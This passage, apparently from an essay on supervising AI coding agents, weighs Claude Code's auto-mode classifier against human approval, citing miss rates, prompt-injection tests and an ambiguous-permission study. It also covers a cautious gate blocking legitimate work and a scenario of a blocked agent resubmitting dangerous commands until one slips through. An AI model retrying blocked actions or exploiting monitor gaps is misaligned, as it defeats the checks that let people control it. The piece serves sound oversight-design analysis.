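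The testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destroyed database would not have affected them, so they may have been less careful than a programmer working on her own project. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. Still, planting the commands let the study directly measure how often testers missed them.

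The 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study is far below the rates in the other two experiments. Yan's first group blocked about 60 per cent of overreaching actions, and the volunteers with the shortest description in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests. The tasks differed, but bad requests were also rarer in Anthropic's study, which had one per session, whereas they made up 39 per cent of the actions in Yan's study and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues'. People who search baggage scans also miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare, which suggests that short experiments with many bad requests overestimate how well people review in daily use.

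Anthropic reports three further comparisons that are harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic improved it, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks through hidden instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only about one in a thousand succeeded with the checks bypassed, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds.

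The classifier may do much worse when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. An edit within the project is easy to reverse until another program acts on the edited file. The situations were chosen to be difficult, so the 81 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use.

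### Whether auto mode moves the person too far away

Critics can object that auto mode moves the user further from the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The user sees fewer of the agent's steps, and may know less about the state of the work when she has to take over. The loss of awareness in Endsley and Kiris's experiment with the expert system partly supports this worry.

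The reply is that a user who approves 97 per cent of requests was not watching the actions closely before auto mode either. A tester who refused one dangerous command in twenty after a long session had formal control but provided hardly any protection. For such users, auto mode is probably safer, and they could spend the time saved reviewing plans and results. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they review them more critically than individual requests.

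Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks each action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Classifier failures may also spread more widely than human ones, because a command that gets past the classifier once may get past it for every customer, while human reviewers miss different things on different days.

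A blocked agent can also try again. The system instructs it to find a safer way, and stops it and calls the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If an agent instead kept submitting dangerous commands, and the classifier missed 11 per cent of them independently, the chance that one got through before the third block would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 per cent. This is a pessimistic case, because most agents will take the safer route and the classifier would probably give similar commands the same verdict. Even so, the risk per task can be higher than the miss rate per command.

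Anthropic's tests count the commands that the classifier blocks. They don't measure how long users take to notice a dangerous command that the classifier lets through, which is when human override matters. A company could measure this by planting harmless errors after the classifier and comparing how quickly they are noticed by users who see every request and by users in auto mode.

### What happens when nobody answers

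All of these designs need a rule for what the agent does if a person doesn't respond. Under the wholesaler's original arrangement, the agent went ahead if nobody responded. If each payment required approval, the agent would not pay without a response.

When Claude Code's auto mode runs without a user interface, it ends the process after too many blocked actions, because there is nobody to ask. Stopping is safe if the half-finished work does no harm, but not if the agent has just moved half the records from one database to another or, like Waymo's taxis, has stopped in someone's way. Designers therefore have to choose the points at which an agent may stop and keep the steps between them short.

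A cautious default can block legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues' gate blocked actions when there wasn't enough evidence to assess them. One of the two models finished 83 per cent of its legitimate tasks with complete records and 77 per cent with part of the record missing. Better records would reduce this loss. Sending uncertain cases to a person would too, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, but it would bring back some of the requests that reviewers tire of.

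A company can also give an agent permission that expires unless someone renews it. For example, the supervisor could authorise payments for an hour at a time, so that they stop if she is ill or called away, even if no one has noticed a fault. The argument for this rests on engineering reasoning. Its weakness is that renewing permission every hour could become as automatic as clicking "approve", so she should renew it only after checking a few recent payments against the bank's records. The timer has to run in the gateway or at the bank, because an agent that ignores a stop message may also ignore an expiry time.
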